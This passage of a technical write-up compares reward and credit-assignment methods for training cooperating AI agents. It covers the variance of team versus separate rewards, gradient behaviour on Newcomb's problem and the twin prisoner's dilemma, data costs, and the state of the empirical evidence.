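Shared rewards are noisy because each agent's reward depends partly on chance in the other agents' results. Suppose ten agents work on separate parts of a program, and each part independently has a 50% chance of succeeding and earning 1. The variance of the team's total reward is 2.5, compared with 0.25 for a single part. A developer who wants clearer feedback therefore has a reason to score each agent only on its own part.

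Scoring the parts separately amounts to subtracting the other agents' rewards as a baseline, which is valid only if an agent's actions do not affect those rewards. Suppose each success earns a reward of 1, and helping a colleague lowers an agent's own chance of success by 10 percentage points but raises the colleague's by 30. Helping then raises the expected team reward by 0.2 but lowers the agent's expected separate score by 0.1, so training on separate scores discourages it. A counterfactual baseline, as described earlier, is a safer way to reduce the noise because it keeps the effect of the help in the agent's score.

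### Cost, noise and evidence

The table gives the slope that each method follows in single rounds, with a policy-reading predictor or a twin that draws its own action:

| Method | Newcomb's problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma | A baseline must not depend on |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | −5 | −1 | The action |
| Evolution strategies, same perturbation for both twins | +5 | +1 | The perturbation |
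| Performative gradient with a known response | +5 | +1 | For each score, the event it belongs to |
| Credit for the simulated run or the twin's action | +5 | +1 | For each run, its own action |
| LOLA | −5 | −1 | For each score, the action it belongs to |
| Team reward | −5 | +1 | The action, including its effects on teammates |

Comparing policies usually takes more data than comparing actions. At p = 0.5, REINFORCE needs about 16 rounds of Newcomb's problem before the gap between the two actions is twice its standard error. Comparing a policy with p = 0.6 to one with p = 0.4 takes about 480 rounds in total, and comparing p = 0.51 to p = 0.49 takes about 50,000. Larger perturbations reduce the noise, but in a neural network they also damage the model's other abilities.

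Evolution strategies offset some of this overhead because they need only the models' answers and rewards, which saves the memory that calculating gradients would take. Crediting a simulated run takes even fewer resources when the predictor has to run the model anyway, but a developer has to notice that the run is a prediction and trace which rewards it caused. A team reward requires almost no additions to the training setup.

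The evidence for these methods is uneven. Piche and colleagues tested Advantage Alignment and team rewards on language models in social dilemmas. The experiments with evolution strategies on language models used puzzles and questions about the model's own knowledge, where nothing responds to the policy. Basu and colleagues tested their algorithms in small simulated environments, as did Chen and Huang. Only mathematical arguments support crediting simulated runs.
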